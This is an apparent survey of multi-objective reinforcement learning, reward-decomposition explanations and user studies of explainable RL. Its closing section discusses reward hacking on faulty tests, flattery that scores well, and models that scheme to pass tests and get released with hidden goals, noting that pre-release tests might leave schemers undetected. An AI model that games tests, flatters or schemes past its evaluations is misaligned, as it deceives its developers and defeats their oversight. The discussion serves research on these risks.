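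A designer who decides how to trade off the objectives before training gets one policy. The designer can instead train a set of policies that covers the Pareto front and choose among them afterwards, or train a single network that takes the objectives' weights as an extra input. In either case, designers usually combine the objectives in a weighted sum, even though weighted sums can't pick out every policy on some Pareto fronts.

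*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) argues against fixing the rule for trading off objectives in advance, because this forces a decision while the consequences are still uncertain and leaves it to the system's developer when it belongs to the people affected. Priorities also change. In an example from *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a walking robot should move fast when it has plenty of energy and conserve energy when it doesn't.

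### What a multi-objective agent can report

Vamplew and colleagues think the design also improves explanations. When something goes wrong, they write, a single-objective system can report little more than the state it perceived and that its action maximised its reward. A multi-objective system can report which trade-off it made and what would have happened under a different one, which helps people judge whether the trade-off was the mistake.

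For example, if the delivery robot gets 1 point for each parcel and loses $c$ points for each bump, the fast policy scores $40-2c$, the balanced one $36-0.8c$ and the careful one $30-0.2c$.

| Cost of a bump, in parcels | Fast | Balanced | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 34.4 | 29.6 |
| 5 | 30 | 32 | 29 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 26 |

With a penalty of 2 parcels per bump, the robot uses the fast policy. The fast and balanced policies tie when $40-2c=36-0.8c$, where $c$ is the penalty, which gives $c\approx 3.3$. The balanced and careful policies tie at $c=10$. So if someone complains about a bump, the robot can report that it drove fast because its settings count a bump as equal to losing two parcels. With a penalty between 3.3 and 10, it would have used the balanced policy, delivering 4 fewer parcels and bumping into people 1.2 fewer times a day. This comparison uses policies the robot has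 learned, unlike the guess from the decomposed Q-values.

Vamplew and colleagues argue for their claim but don't test it on users. The claim also understates what single-objective agents can explain. An agent trained on one fixed total can still report the parts of that total if its designers kept them, as Juozapaitis and colleagues' agents do. But it has no policies for other priorities, so the advantage of the multi-objective design is in answering questions about them.

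*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) argues for separate objectives because they can help an agent explain its intentions. Its example is a robot whose primary objective is to tidy a room efficiently and whose secondary objective is to avoid damaging delicate things. People who share the room can't tell which objective is guiding the robot at a given moment. If it takes the long way round a table, it may be protecting a vase or it may be lost. An agent that tracks the two objectives separately has the information to tell people why it took that route.

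Separate objectives make the chosen weights visible but don't explain why they were chosen. Counting a bump as much as two parcels explains why the robot drove fast, but a person it hit will want to know who decided on that weight. Possibly nobody did. Suppose a manager looked at the table of policies and picked the balanced one because 0.8 bumps a day sounded tolerable. Any weight between 3.3 and 10 parcels per bump is consistent with this choice. If the robot then reports that it drives this way because a bump counts as much as five parcels, it is citing a number that somebody calculated afterwards to fit the manager's choice.

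### Review and adjust

Vamplew and colleagues expect people to get the objectives and weights wrong at first, so they propose what they call a review-and-adjust cycle. The agent learns a set of policies that covers all the trade-offs people might want, then selects and carries out the one that best fits the current priorities. An overseer, either a person or another AI system, then reviews the outcome, routinely or after an incident.

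The fix depends on what the review finds. If the robot bumps into people twice a day, as predicted, and the people in the office find this unacceptable, the overseer changes the weights and the robot switches to a policy it already has, without retraining. If the robot was predicted to bump into people 0.8 times a day but does so twice, its estimates are wrong and it needs more training. If people complain that it keeps blocking a fire exit, the designers have left out an objective and must change the system itself. The overseer could not tell these cases apart from a scalar total that was lower than expected.

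The agent should also detect when it lacks information about which trade-off people want. In Vamplew and colleagues' example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to products. The system should ask a responsible person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time for either, and the system has to act first and report the decision for review. Vamplew and colleagues concede that none of this guarantees control over a superhuman system, which might deceive its overseers or reason in ways that people can't follow.

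An agent may not learn the policy that its stated priorities favour. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) ran a standard multi-objective version of Q-learning 20 times on a small task called Space Traders, and only one run ended with the desired policy. With a modified algorithm, 14 of 20 runs did. In the runs that ended with a different policy, it would have been false to say that the agent acted as it did because its priorities favoured the policy it followed.

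### Trade-off explanations from a planner

Planners avoid most of that problem because they compute a policy from a known model of the environment. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a planner that generates explanations of a delivery robot's routes. The planner chooses routes by minimising a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas.

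To explain a route, the planner looks for alternatives that are better on one objective. For travel time, for instance, it solves the planning problem again with the constraint that the new route must be faster by a set amount. This minimum excludes savings too small to matter to the user, such as two seconds. The planner repeats this for the other objectives and fills in a template of the form "I could do this instead, but it would make that worse, and the gain isn't worth the loss". It might, for example, reject a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions is 0.4 higher. If no route does better on some objective, the planner reports that its current value is the best possible.

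Most people understand minutes and collisions, but not an intrusiveness score of 9. Instead of the score, the planner reports that the robot will be "non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2 locations".

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 99 people recruited online. Each participant got a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, and had to judge whether the robot's route was the best one at those prices. The robot had planned with priorities that matched those prices in half the scenarios and with different priorities in the rest. Everyone saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty participants also saw the explanations, with one to three alternatives.

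The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8, which would take someone from 50% correct to 79%. They also raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When the robot's priorities differed from people's own, their odds of answering correctly were lower by a factor of about 2.7, but they were no less confident.

This is good evidence that trade-off explanations help people catch a robot with the wrong priorities, but it is less clear which part of the explanation helped. Participants had to decide whether a better route existed, and the explanations showed them other routes with the changes in time, collisions and intrusiveness. They could add up these changes and ignore the robot's reasoning. A third group that saw the same alternatives without the reasoning would have shown whether the reasoning helped.

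The planner found the best route first and then generated alternatives to explain it, so the wording "I decided not to do that" also wrongly suggests that it considered the alternative and turned it down. The comparison is still correct, because the alternative has a higher weighted cost.

### Policies with similar scores and different behaviour

A planner that shows three alternatives is easy to follow, but a learned front can contain a hundred policies or more. In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) call multi-objective learning inherently more explainable than single-objective learning, but point out that comparing so many policies takes a lot of effort. Most of these policies are neural networks that the user knows only by their returns. They propose grouping the policies by both returns and behaviour.

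To summarise behaviour, they run each policy 50 times and keep the five states in which the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for groups of policies that are similar in both returns and behaviour. It produces several possible groupings, some of which reflect returns more closely and others behaviour. The algorithm clearly beat a standard clustering method in one of four environments and performed about the same in the others, on a measure of how well the groupings cover the range between those two extremes.

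Osika and colleagues studied a simulated highway where the car should drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right. Training produced 12 policies, all of which avoided collisions. The researchers grouped the policies once by returns and once by behaviour, and the two groupings mostly agreed no better than chance. Three of the policies were fast and had similar returns. Videos showed that two of them overtook flexibly while the third stayed well behind the car in front, which someone choosing from a table of returns could not have known.

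Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases systematically in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*. They recorded 50 runs of each policy and used a neural network to place each run on a map where similar behaviours are close together. They then checked whether neighbours on the Pareto front are also neighbours on the map. A score of 1 means the neighbourhoods match perfectly.

In one test, designed to fail, a submarine has to trade the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Treasures lie on both sides of its starting point, so policies with almost the same returns may head in opposite directions. The scores were about 0.5, compared with nearly 1 when the treasures lay along a smooth slope on one side. If the left side were another country's territorial waters, the direction would matter a great deal, but the two rewards would not reflect that.

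On simulated robots the mismatch was much rarer. A running robot with 80 policies scored 0.99, and a one-legged hopper with 160 policies scored about 0.95. So on these tasks, policies with similar returns usually behave alike. But two neighbouring hopper policies with similar returns moved very differently. One threw the hopper's torso forward with large, abrupt movements, while the other kept it upright and moved smoothly.

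Named objectives therefore make the reward understandable, but not the policy. Every number in the hopper's reward can have a clear meaning without any of them measuring its movement style, which might well determine whether anyone wants the robot in their house. Mone and colleagues' method finds pairs of policies worth comparing, but a person still has to watch the videos, decide whether the difference matters, and perhaps add an objective.

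### Connecting trade-offs to parameters and behaviour

Two recent methods try to say something about what lies between the weights and the returns. Xia, Wang and Herrmann (2025), in *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, work with the parameters of the policy network. They train a few policies at evenly spaced weights, then retrain each one briefly at a slightly different weighting and record how its parameters change. If $\theta_w$ and $\theta_{w'}$ are the parameters before and after, they generate new policies by moving further in the same direction:

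$$\theta_\alpha=\theta_w+\alpha\,(\theta_{w'}-\theta_w)$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the returns move along the front, for example towards more speed and higher energy use. The method then keeps the policies that no other policy dominates and trains them a little more.

This works well for finding policies. Sets of policies are usually compared by hypervolume, the volume of the space of returns that a set covers, measured from a fixed poor result. On a two-objective version of the hopper, Xia and colleagues reached a hypervolume of 4.87 (in units of 100,000), compared with 3.75 for the best of four earlier methods. They reached 4.76 even without the final training.

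The claim to interpretability is harder to assess, since the paper doesn't test whether anyone understands the policies better. A user could adjust $\alpha$ and know roughly what trade-off to expect, at least near the policy where it was measured. This is useful for understanding a set of policies, but the direction is a long list of changes to network parameters and doesn't explain why the hopper bends its knee at a particular moment.

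Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) examine behaviour more directly in *TREX*, testing which of an agent's habits serve which objective. For a given weighting of the objectives, they record 25 episodes of a trained agent, cut them into overlapping segments of 20 steps and group similar segments into clusters. They then train one new policy to imitate all the recordings, and others that each imitate the recordings with one cluster removed. If removing a cluster raises returns for speed and lowers returns for energy saving, the behaviour in that cluster presumably saves energy by limiting speed.

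The clearest results come from a two-legged running robot with equal weights on speed and energy saving.

| Recordings used for training | Return for speed | Return for energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

In the videos, cluster 0 consists of short, slow hops, so it makes sense that the robot runs faster without it. Clusters 1 and 2 both consist of longer, faster strides. Removing cluster 2 slowed the robot down as expected, but removing cluster 1 made it faster, which is harder to explain from the videos. Perhaps cluster 1 is the slower of the two, so removing it raises the average speed of what remains.

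For a four-legged robot rewarded for distance in two directions, removing one cluster of segments reduced both returns by 13 to 14%. In those segments, the robot moved diagonally. Moving diagonally serves both objectives without a trade-off, so an explanation in terms of trade-offs would miss it.

TREX explains the imitator's behaviour, though, which can differ from the original agent's. With equal weights, the running robot's imitator earned 1,781 for speed, while the original earned 1,975. For a swimming robot at one weighting, the gap was proportionally far larger, 70 against 51, and exceeded many of the effects of removing a cluster. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge this problem, as well as the computation needed to train another policy for every cluster. When the weights strongly favoured speed, removing any one cluster barely changed the running robot's returns, so the method explained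 little in that case.

### A few policies in place of many

If large sets of policies are hard to read, learning fewer can help. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026) train a few "basis policies". For each recorded run, the algorithm calculates which basis policy would do best under the current weights, and only that policy learns from the run. This prevents experience gathered under one set of priorities from degrading a policy meant for another.

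With a weighted sum, provably no mixture of the basis policies can beat the best single one. An explanation can therefore be as short as "given these weights, policy 2 has the highest weighted return of the three." In tests of two to five policies, three gave the best hypervolume for the running robot and the hopper, and five for the four-legged robot. On all three robots, the method covered more of the Pareto front than the earlier methods tested (5.17 million against 5.00 million for the next best on the running robot).

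Zhang and colleagues also estimate how much each training run contributed to the final result. Retraining without each run would take far too long, so they estimate the performance for a sample of subsets of the runs and fit a curve that predicts it for the rest. The curve can capture cases where two runs help only in combination. They apply the same procedure to whole tasks or objectives. In an artificial environment built around such combinations, the curve's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true effects, compared with 0.16 for a method that adds up separate contributions. On a set of small maze tasks the advantage was slight, 0.41 against 0.37. An engineer can use these estimates to find which experience made a policy good or bad, but not to explain any single action.

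### Separate scores for language models

Developers also train language models on several scores at once. They may train a separate reward model for each principle, such as honesty or politeness, or one model that rates several attributes. They may also use a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks each answer against. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming a dangerous drug combination, 3 for advising the patient to call a doctor and 1 for staying under 200 words. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) recommend vector rewards for this kind of training because a single number may be inadequate when values conflict or several groups have a stake.

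Separate scores explain the grade very well. If an answer got 6 points out of 9, anyone can see that it lost points for failing to advise calling a doctor, and can check whether the grader was right. The scores may not explain the answer itself, because in the usual set-up a weighted sum combines them into one number before they reach the model, for example with accuracy counting for 60%, clarity for 30% and courtesy for 10%.

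| | Accuracy | Clarity | Courtesy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Answer B | 6 | 10 | 6 | 7.2 |

If two answers receive the same total score, one mainly for accuracy and the other mainly for clarity, training that uses only the total reinforces them equally and gives the model no signal about the difference. The model also may not calculate anything like these separate scores when it writes. A polite phrase may come from training on a courtesy score, or the model may have learned it from ordinary text before anyone graded its answers.

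A set of models trained with different weights gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues applied their method to two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, with a separate small set of added parameters for each basis policy. They used HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, two datasets of answers rated on several qualities. The table gives the hypervolume for their method, a single policy, and the same number of basis policies with training runs assigned at random.

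| Model and data | Single policy | Random assignment | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The gains are small, and for Llama, routing was hardly better than random assignment. Hypervolume is calculated from the scores, so it measures which scores the models can reach, not the reasons for their answers. But the design also allows someone to compare sets of priorities more directly, by putting the same question to two of the basis policies and reading their answers.

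To find out whether a particular score shaped an answer, a developer would have to retrain the model without it, much as Rajapakse and colleagues did with clusters of behaviour. If the medical model still tells patients to call a doctor after retraining without that line of the rubric, the 3 points explain its grade but aren't needed to explain its advice.

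## User studies of whether reward explanations help people

Researchers seldom test whether people can use explanations built from rewards. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

Anderson and colleagues argued for separate Q-values because totals hide benefits and drawbacks. They tested the idea on 124 people at Oregon State University. None had studied computer science or taken an AI course, though 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The participants watched an agent play a simple game in which it controls a tank. At each of 14 decision points, the tank has to attack one of four areas of the map, which contain objects such as enemy forts and friendly towns. It gains points for damaging enemies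 and loses them for damaging friends or being damaged.

The control group saw only the map, the tank's actions and the score. A second group also saw bars showing the expected reward of each action, split into six types. A third group instead saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affect the agent's values, and the last group saw both.

### Describing the agent and predicting its next move

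At the end of the two-hour session, all participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored each description, giving 25% for each of four basic ideas, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (F = 8.37, p = 0.005). If the explanations had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up in about 1 in 200 experiments.

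Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did better on average than those who didn't (F = 6.45, p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (F = 3.00, p = 0.086). But reward bars alone were not significantly better than no explanation, so the group that saw both may account for much of the advantage for reward bars.

Reward bars and saliency maps drew people's attention to different aspects of the agent's behaviour. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the tank behaves differently when it is about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

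No group got better at predicting the tank's next target over the session. Participants had to predict before they saw the explanation for that decision, so explanations could help only through what people had learned from earlier ones. At four decision points, at least 75% of the control group was right anyway. At three others, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst. At one of these three, a control participant guessed correctly that the tank would attack the weakest enemy, while people with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account.

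At another point, the tank attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of three similar ones, and everyone who had seen only reward bars got its choice wrong. According to Anderson and colleagues, the key was how much the agent attended to its own health, which the saliency maps showed but the bars did not.

Participants who saw both explanations also ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer report of the same experiment, found that the combination imposed a disproportionately high mental load, as measured by a standard NASA questionnaire.

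### Spotting a misplaced fear

The tank had a fault that its behaviour didn't reveal. It predicted large penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies and would later fire at a friend only if it had no other option. This happened because it learned with a form of drSARSA, which estimates values for an agent that still makes random exploratory moves.

Eight participants pointed out this fear, and all eight had seen reward bars. If half of the participants had seen the bars and the bars made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. Anderson and colleagues compared 18 kinds of remark, which makes it more likely that one would split this sharply by chance. But the split is also to be expected, since the fault was in the values and only the bars displayed them.

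The participant with the highest-scoring description worked out that the tank put a positive value on its own destruction because it expected to harm allies if it survived. Most of the roughly sixty people who saw the bars didn't mention the fault. Nobody had asked them to look for faults, so some may have noticed it and left it out.

### Naming an agent's priorities

Reward explanations show the clearest benefits in studies that ask participants which rewards an agent prioritizes. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained simulated cars with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping right. One car, named "Fast and Furious", got 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. Participants looked at several situations for each car and then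 said, for each pair of rewards, which one the car prioritized or whether it gave them equal priority. A parallel experiment used three agents that play Ms Pacman, each trained with different reward weights. After screening, there were 127 participants for the cars and 159 for Ms Pacman.

Some participants watched short videos, and others saw still images with reward bars. The researchers picked the situations either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that looks for moments when the choice of action matters most. Reward bars improved accuracy in both experiments with either selection method (p < 0.02 for the cars, p < 0.001 for Ms Pacman). HIGHLIGHTS helped people who watched videos of Ms Pacman but not those who watched videos of the cars.

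When people saw reward bars, showing them decisive moments rather than random ones made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped in hard cases. For the agent Fast and Furious, whose two main rewards were fairly close, people with bars got 55% right on decisive moments and 44% on random ones, while people with videos got 26% and 18% respectively.

The bars probably help more here than in predicting the tank's moves because a chart with a tall bar for speed and a short one for keeping right nearly gives away the answer. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have been "too suited" to the task. In Ms Pacman they based the correct answers partly on the agents' Q-values, so to some extent they were testing whether people could read the chart. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point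 out that asking people for an agent's goal is not a useful test if the explanation already contains it.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) used similar cars and added a different explanation, a video in which the car carries out its chosen action while a red rectangle shows where it would have gone if it had started with its second choice. In the first of two experiments, 115 participants each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 participants each saw all three kinds. Participants rated their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7.

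| Explanation | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment | Satisfaction, first experiment | Satisfaction, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of behaviour only | 31% | – | 5.40 | – |
| Videos of both actions | 42% | 40% | 4.90 | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% | 5.29 | 5.04 |

Combining the bars and videos was significantly better than using either alone, and the difference between bars and videos was not significant. The combination always came last in the second experiment, so practice could explain some of its advantage there, but not in the first. The result makes sense because the bars show the car's expected reward and the video shows the actions it takes to get that reward. One participant found each confusing without the other.

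These scores are still low. People who saw only the reward bars were wrong more than half the time about which of two things the car gave more weight to, even though the chart was about exactly that. Guessing would get about 33% right if people could also answer that the car weighted the two equally, as they could in the earlier study.

### Recognising a goal from the timing of rewards

Towers and colleagues tested whether people could recognise an agent's goal from the rewards it expects at each future step. They trained four Ms Pacman agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation, by choosing which of these goals the agent had. Guessing would get 25% right.

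The time-split explanation was a chart of the expected reward at each of the next 40 steps, with a summary in words. The other explanations were a video of the agent in a similar past situation, a sentence describing the agent's next action, and a saliency map. Participants rated their confidence and understanding from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct | Confidence | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
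| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Time-split rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 3.23 |

People shown time-split rewards did better than guessing mostly because of the agent whose goal was to lose a life. They recognised it 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only agent with negative rewards. They did little better than chance on the other three agents.

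The chart contained enough information to tell the three agents apart. The dot-eater expects a reward of 1 every two or three steps, the survivor expects 0.5 at every step, and the agent that hunts pills and ghosts expects a reward only every 20 to 30 steps. But people who saw the survivor's rewards mistook it for the dot-eater 42 times and recognised it only 27 times.

Towers (2025) reports the same survey in more detail in a doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, and suggests that participants lacked the technical knowledge to connect patterns of reward to goals. This may be right, but the 39 participants who had studied or built AI did no better across the four explanations than the 61 who hadn't (33.0% against 36.2%). Participants also didn't improve with practice, though they got no feedback.

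The written summaries, which the language model GPT-4o produced from the list of expected rewards, are another possible weak point. In one of the thesis's examples, from the game Breakout, the largest expected reward was 0.27. Each brick is worth 1, so the agent had a 27% chance of breaking a brick at that step. GPT-4o wrote that the agent was likely to break a brick "with a high level of confidence", which would have misled a reader who trusted the summary over the chart.

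### Feeling satisfied and being right

None of these studies found that people were good judges of how much an explanation had helped them. In Towers and colleagues' survey, participants thought they understood the one-sentence description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they got about half as many answers right with it. Their very confident answers were right 20.8% of the time with that description. With time-split rewards, such answers were right 35.5% of the time, hardly more than average.

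People can also do better with explanations they like less. In Amitai and colleagues' first experiment, the people who got no explanation beyond a summary were the most satisfied and the least accurate, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the second experiment, 53% of participants ranked the combination of bars and videos last, even though participants did best with it. Septon and colleagues likewise found that reward bars made people more accurate than videos did, but no more satisfied. So asking people only whether they like reward bars will miss most of the benefit, and finding that they like some other explanation is very weak evidence that it helps them.

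The one study here that includes a bare Q-value supports only limited conclusions. Cruz and colleagues had 228 people rate how useful a robot's explanations were, from 0 to 10. For a move to the right, for example, some people got a Q-value of 0.621 as the reason, and others got an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. Non-experts rated the probability explanations as more useful, and those ratings varied less.

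The robot can calculate such a probability from the Q-value $Q$ and the total reward $R^T$ for finishing the task:

$$\hat{P} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q}{R^T}+1$$

With a final reward of 1, a Q-value of 0.621 converts to 89.7%, the figure in the survey. The two explanations therefore contain the same information in different units, and people preferred the familiar unit. Their usefulness ratings don't show whether they understood the robot any better.

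### The cost of a contrast

Participants in Cruz and colleagues' study also favoured explanations that compared the chosen action with another. This fits people's general preference for contrasts and seems to support reward difference explanations.

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, measured performance and got a less favourable result. Participants used decision trees to predict an agent's next move in a maze. The trees described the agent's whole policy without referring to reward. A complete tree gave the action for every situation. A contrastive tree gave an action only where the agent differed from "Alice", a character whose simple policy participants had memorised, and otherwise labelled the action as the same as Alice's.

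People were significantly faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when the complete one was smaller. They also found small complete trees easier. The contrastive tree had no significant advantage even when it was the smaller one. Accuracy was high with both and did not differ significantly, at 83–90% for complete trees and 72–92% for contrastive ones. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so these results come from the more capable participants.

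This is at most indirect evidence against reward bars, because someone comparing two sets of bars can see both and doesn't have to remember how Alice moves. Narayanan and colleagues think the contrastive trees may have done worse because keeping her policy in mind took effort. If so, a reward explanation should show the rewards for both actions in full instead of only the difference between them, at least when there are few reward types.

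### Helping people correct a reward

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps people correct a reward that a robot has learned wrongly. Participants guided the robot by hand to show it the right motion. Some first got an explanation of which features of the task were uncertain in the robot's reward, while others watched the path that the reward rated highest.

People who saw the explanations gave demonstrations that helped the robot learn a better reward, but only if its learning method also adjusted its estimate of how reliable each demonstration was. The explanations did not make the task feel easier, perhaps because everyone still had to move the same robot through the same motion the same number of times. Some people preferred watching the robot's path, which gave them a concrete mistake to fix.

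People who got the explanation also became less consistent on the features it didn't mention, as if they had stopped paying attention to them. That is efficient when the robot correctly identifies where its reward is wrong. But if it has high confidence in an incorrect reward for some other feature, the explanation could steer people away from the feature that needs correcting.

### Missing comparisons and wrong charts

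Most of this evidence comes from small games with agents that researchers designed to be easy to tell apart. Anderson and colleagues built their own game to limit the number of possible actions and warn that the results might not hold for complex strategy games. Septon and colleagues tried different rewards until their cars drove in distinct ways. An engineer with a real system has one agent, often with dozens of reward terms, and no list of four possible goals to choose from.

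The experiments on reward bars also lack a group that sees only the total Q-value of each action. The baseline groups saw no values at all, so some of the benefit could come from seeing any numbers. For example, people with bars often realised that the tank maximises its score, but a single bar labelled "expected score" might have been enough for that. The missing group matters little for the results on naming priorities, because a total isn't broken down by type of reward.

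A bigger concern is that the bars may have been wrong. Both Septon and colleagues and Amitai and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, the rule that produced misleading values in Cliffworld. Each bar therefore shows what the agent would collect if it pursued only that type of reward from the next step onwards. Septon and colleagues write that the values reflect the agent's true policy, which is correct in that the agent acts on their sum. But someone could read the bars correctly, name the car's priorities and still expect it to collect rewards it will never get. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to ask people what the car will achieve, and give some of them a chart whose values are known to be wrong.

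## Experiments on whether trained models pursue their reward

Language models usually don't use Q-values when they write, so there are no expected rewards to chart. People still explain a model's behavior by the reward from its training, for example by saying that it flatters users because flattery scores well. This could mean that reward produced a habit of flattery, or that the model flatters in order to score well. If the model came to believe that flattery now loses points, it would keep flattering under the first explanation and stop under the second.

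### Reward as a cause of learning

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward produces habits and need not become the agent's aim. When someone enjoys a slice of pizza, the brain's reward strengthens the thoughts that led them to eat it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". Few of those thoughts are about reward. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, enough repetitions might lead them to eat for the reward itself. Turner accepts that this can happen but doesn't consider it the default.

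The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Every press strengthens rules like "if there is rubbish ahead, grab it". If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a decision made in order to get the button pressed. If it cares about getting rubbish into bins, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would gradually train it to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

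Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Cheating on a test doesn't show that a model meets this demanding definition, because the model may be chasing its score or may have learned a habit of making tests pass.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always comes with reward. If a robot gets its reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but animals don't generally aim to do that.

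Proofs that an algorithm finds the reward-maximising policy don't show whether trained models pursue their reward, because they typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In Turner's example, a person who learned this way would eventually have to travel across the world to take a very rewarding drug. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly, and many would destroy themselves if they did.

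The essay is mainly about policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the essayist Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. That is plainly true of a robot programmed to pick the action with the largest Q-value, but whether it is true of a robot that has only a policy is an empirical question.

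Turner also expected an agent to learn its task before learning about reward, so that a desire for reward would develop late and stay weak. The essay leaves open how this changes for a language model, which has already learned about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. The thought "the grader will like this" can occur to such a model early in training, and training can strengthen it like any other thought, so Turner's argument doesn't apply.

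### An agent that ran past its coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it and kept going right.

In the training levels, going for the coin and running right earned the same reward, so the reward couldn't favour either. An observer who saw only those levels could have used the reward for the coin to explain every run and correctly predict the next one, yet still been wrong about what the agent was responding to.

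The CoinRun result supports Turner's claim that training also selects for whatever accompanies reward. It is weak evidence about more capable systems, because the CoinRun agent presumably had no concept of reward to pursue.

### Different motives with the same score

The behavioural selection model, which AI safety researchers proposed in 2025, extends this reasoning to systems that do understand their training. It treats an AI model as a collection of computations with varying influence over its actions. A computation gains influence when it leads to actions that training strengthens. Some computations are motives, meaning they favour actions that the AI model predicts will bring about a certain result.

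Suppose a coding model is rewarded for passing tests, and one of the tests is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer. A model whose only goal is correct code will fail that test and lose reward. The table shows three kinds of model that would pass it.

| Motive | Why the model gives the wrong answer | When its behaviour should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward | Passing raises its score | It believes the grader rewards something else |
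| Scheming | A high score helps it get released with its own long-term goal intact | It sees a real chance to gain lasting power |
| A mixture of narrow motives | It has learned to make tests pass, whatever they demand | It meets a task that none of its habits fit |

Since all three earn the same reward, you can't tell from a high score which motive produced it. This resembles the ambiguity in inferring rewards from behaviour, except that here the developers know the reward exactly but don't know what the model is pursuing.

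Other considerations affect which motive is more likely, and they conflict. One general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than dozens of narrow ones. It also works on unfamiliar tasks, where a model with no suitable habit may still be able to guess what scores well. Habits are faster, though, because the model doesn't have to work out what will score well. Some people expect scheming because a high score would serve almost any long-term goal, and there are many such goals. Critics object that counting possible goals doesn't show that scheming is likely unless we know which goals neural network training tends to produce.

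Training may also not find the highest-scoring motives. If a model never tries a particular way of cheating, training can't strengthen it, and much of the model's behaviour still comes from the text it learned from earlier. Some developers also train models on written descriptions of the character they want, and selection by reward doesn't easily explain the effects of that training.

Developers also select models by testing them before release. They could credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, but a schemer would refuse because it wants to be released. This test could therefore remove the reward-seekers and leave the schemers.

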